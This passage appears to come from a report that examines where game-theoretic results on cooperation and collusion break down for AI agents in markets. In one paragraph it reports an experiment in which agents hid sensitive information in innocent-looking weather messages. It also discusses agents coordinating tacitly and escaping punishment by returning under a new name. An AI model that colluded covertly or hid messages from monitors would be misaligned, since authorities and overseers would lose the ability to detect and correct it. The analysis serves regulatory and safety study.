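**The results assume that the players stay the same.** But a company may replace its agent or erase its memory at any time. If the new agent ignores the old record, any punishment the old agent was carrying out ends, and the risk of replacement works like a higher interest rate. In the computing example with outage reports, restraint between very fast agents fails if replacements happen, on average, more than about once every nine days. An agent that can return under a new name escapes punishment altogether.

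The results assume that players choose independently, which may not hold for AI agents. Companies can copy software easily, and rivals may use agents built on the same model. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. Two copies of a model with similar instructions might choose the same action without any threat of punishment, and each might predict the other's actions more accurately than any public signal could reveal them. Different instructions or private data would weaken this effect.

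In the models, a player can never prove how it behaved or commit itself to a strategy. Software can sometimes do both. Hammond and colleagues list mutual simulation, transparency and privacy-preserving monitoring among the directions for research on trust between agents. If an agent could verify the code that will decide another agent's next thousand actions, it could respond to the code instead of to noisy evidence about each action. This would require that the verified code is the version that actually runs and that its owner can't change it quickly.

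The impossibility result for a market price assumes that the players cannot talk secretly. Communication can restore cooperation that noise would otherwise prevent, and an authority may not notice when agents communicate. The CMA cites an experiment by Motwani and co-authors in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. The result would be a poor guarantee against collusion between agents that can do this.

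The theorems about public signals assume that everyone sees the same evidence at the same time. A network delay of a tenth of a second doesn't matter to agents that decide once a day, but agents that decide a hundred times a second make ten decisions before the evidence arrives. The delay may also differ between agents. They may then disagree about whether a punishment has begun, and each may mistake the other's punishment for a new offence. The theorems do not cover this case.

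The theory treats acting and observing as free, but an AI agent uses computing power each time it makes a decision or checks what others have done. An agent that saves money by leaving its action unchanged for an hour has in effect chosen a longer period, even though it could act every second. But its rivals must be able to rely on this delay. If a sudden fall in load would prompt the agent to act at once, it still has the ability to respond quickly that undermines cooperation in the theory. Costly checks are another obstacle, since Lehrer and Solan found that players who must pay a fixed price for each inspection stop cooperating when periods become short enough.
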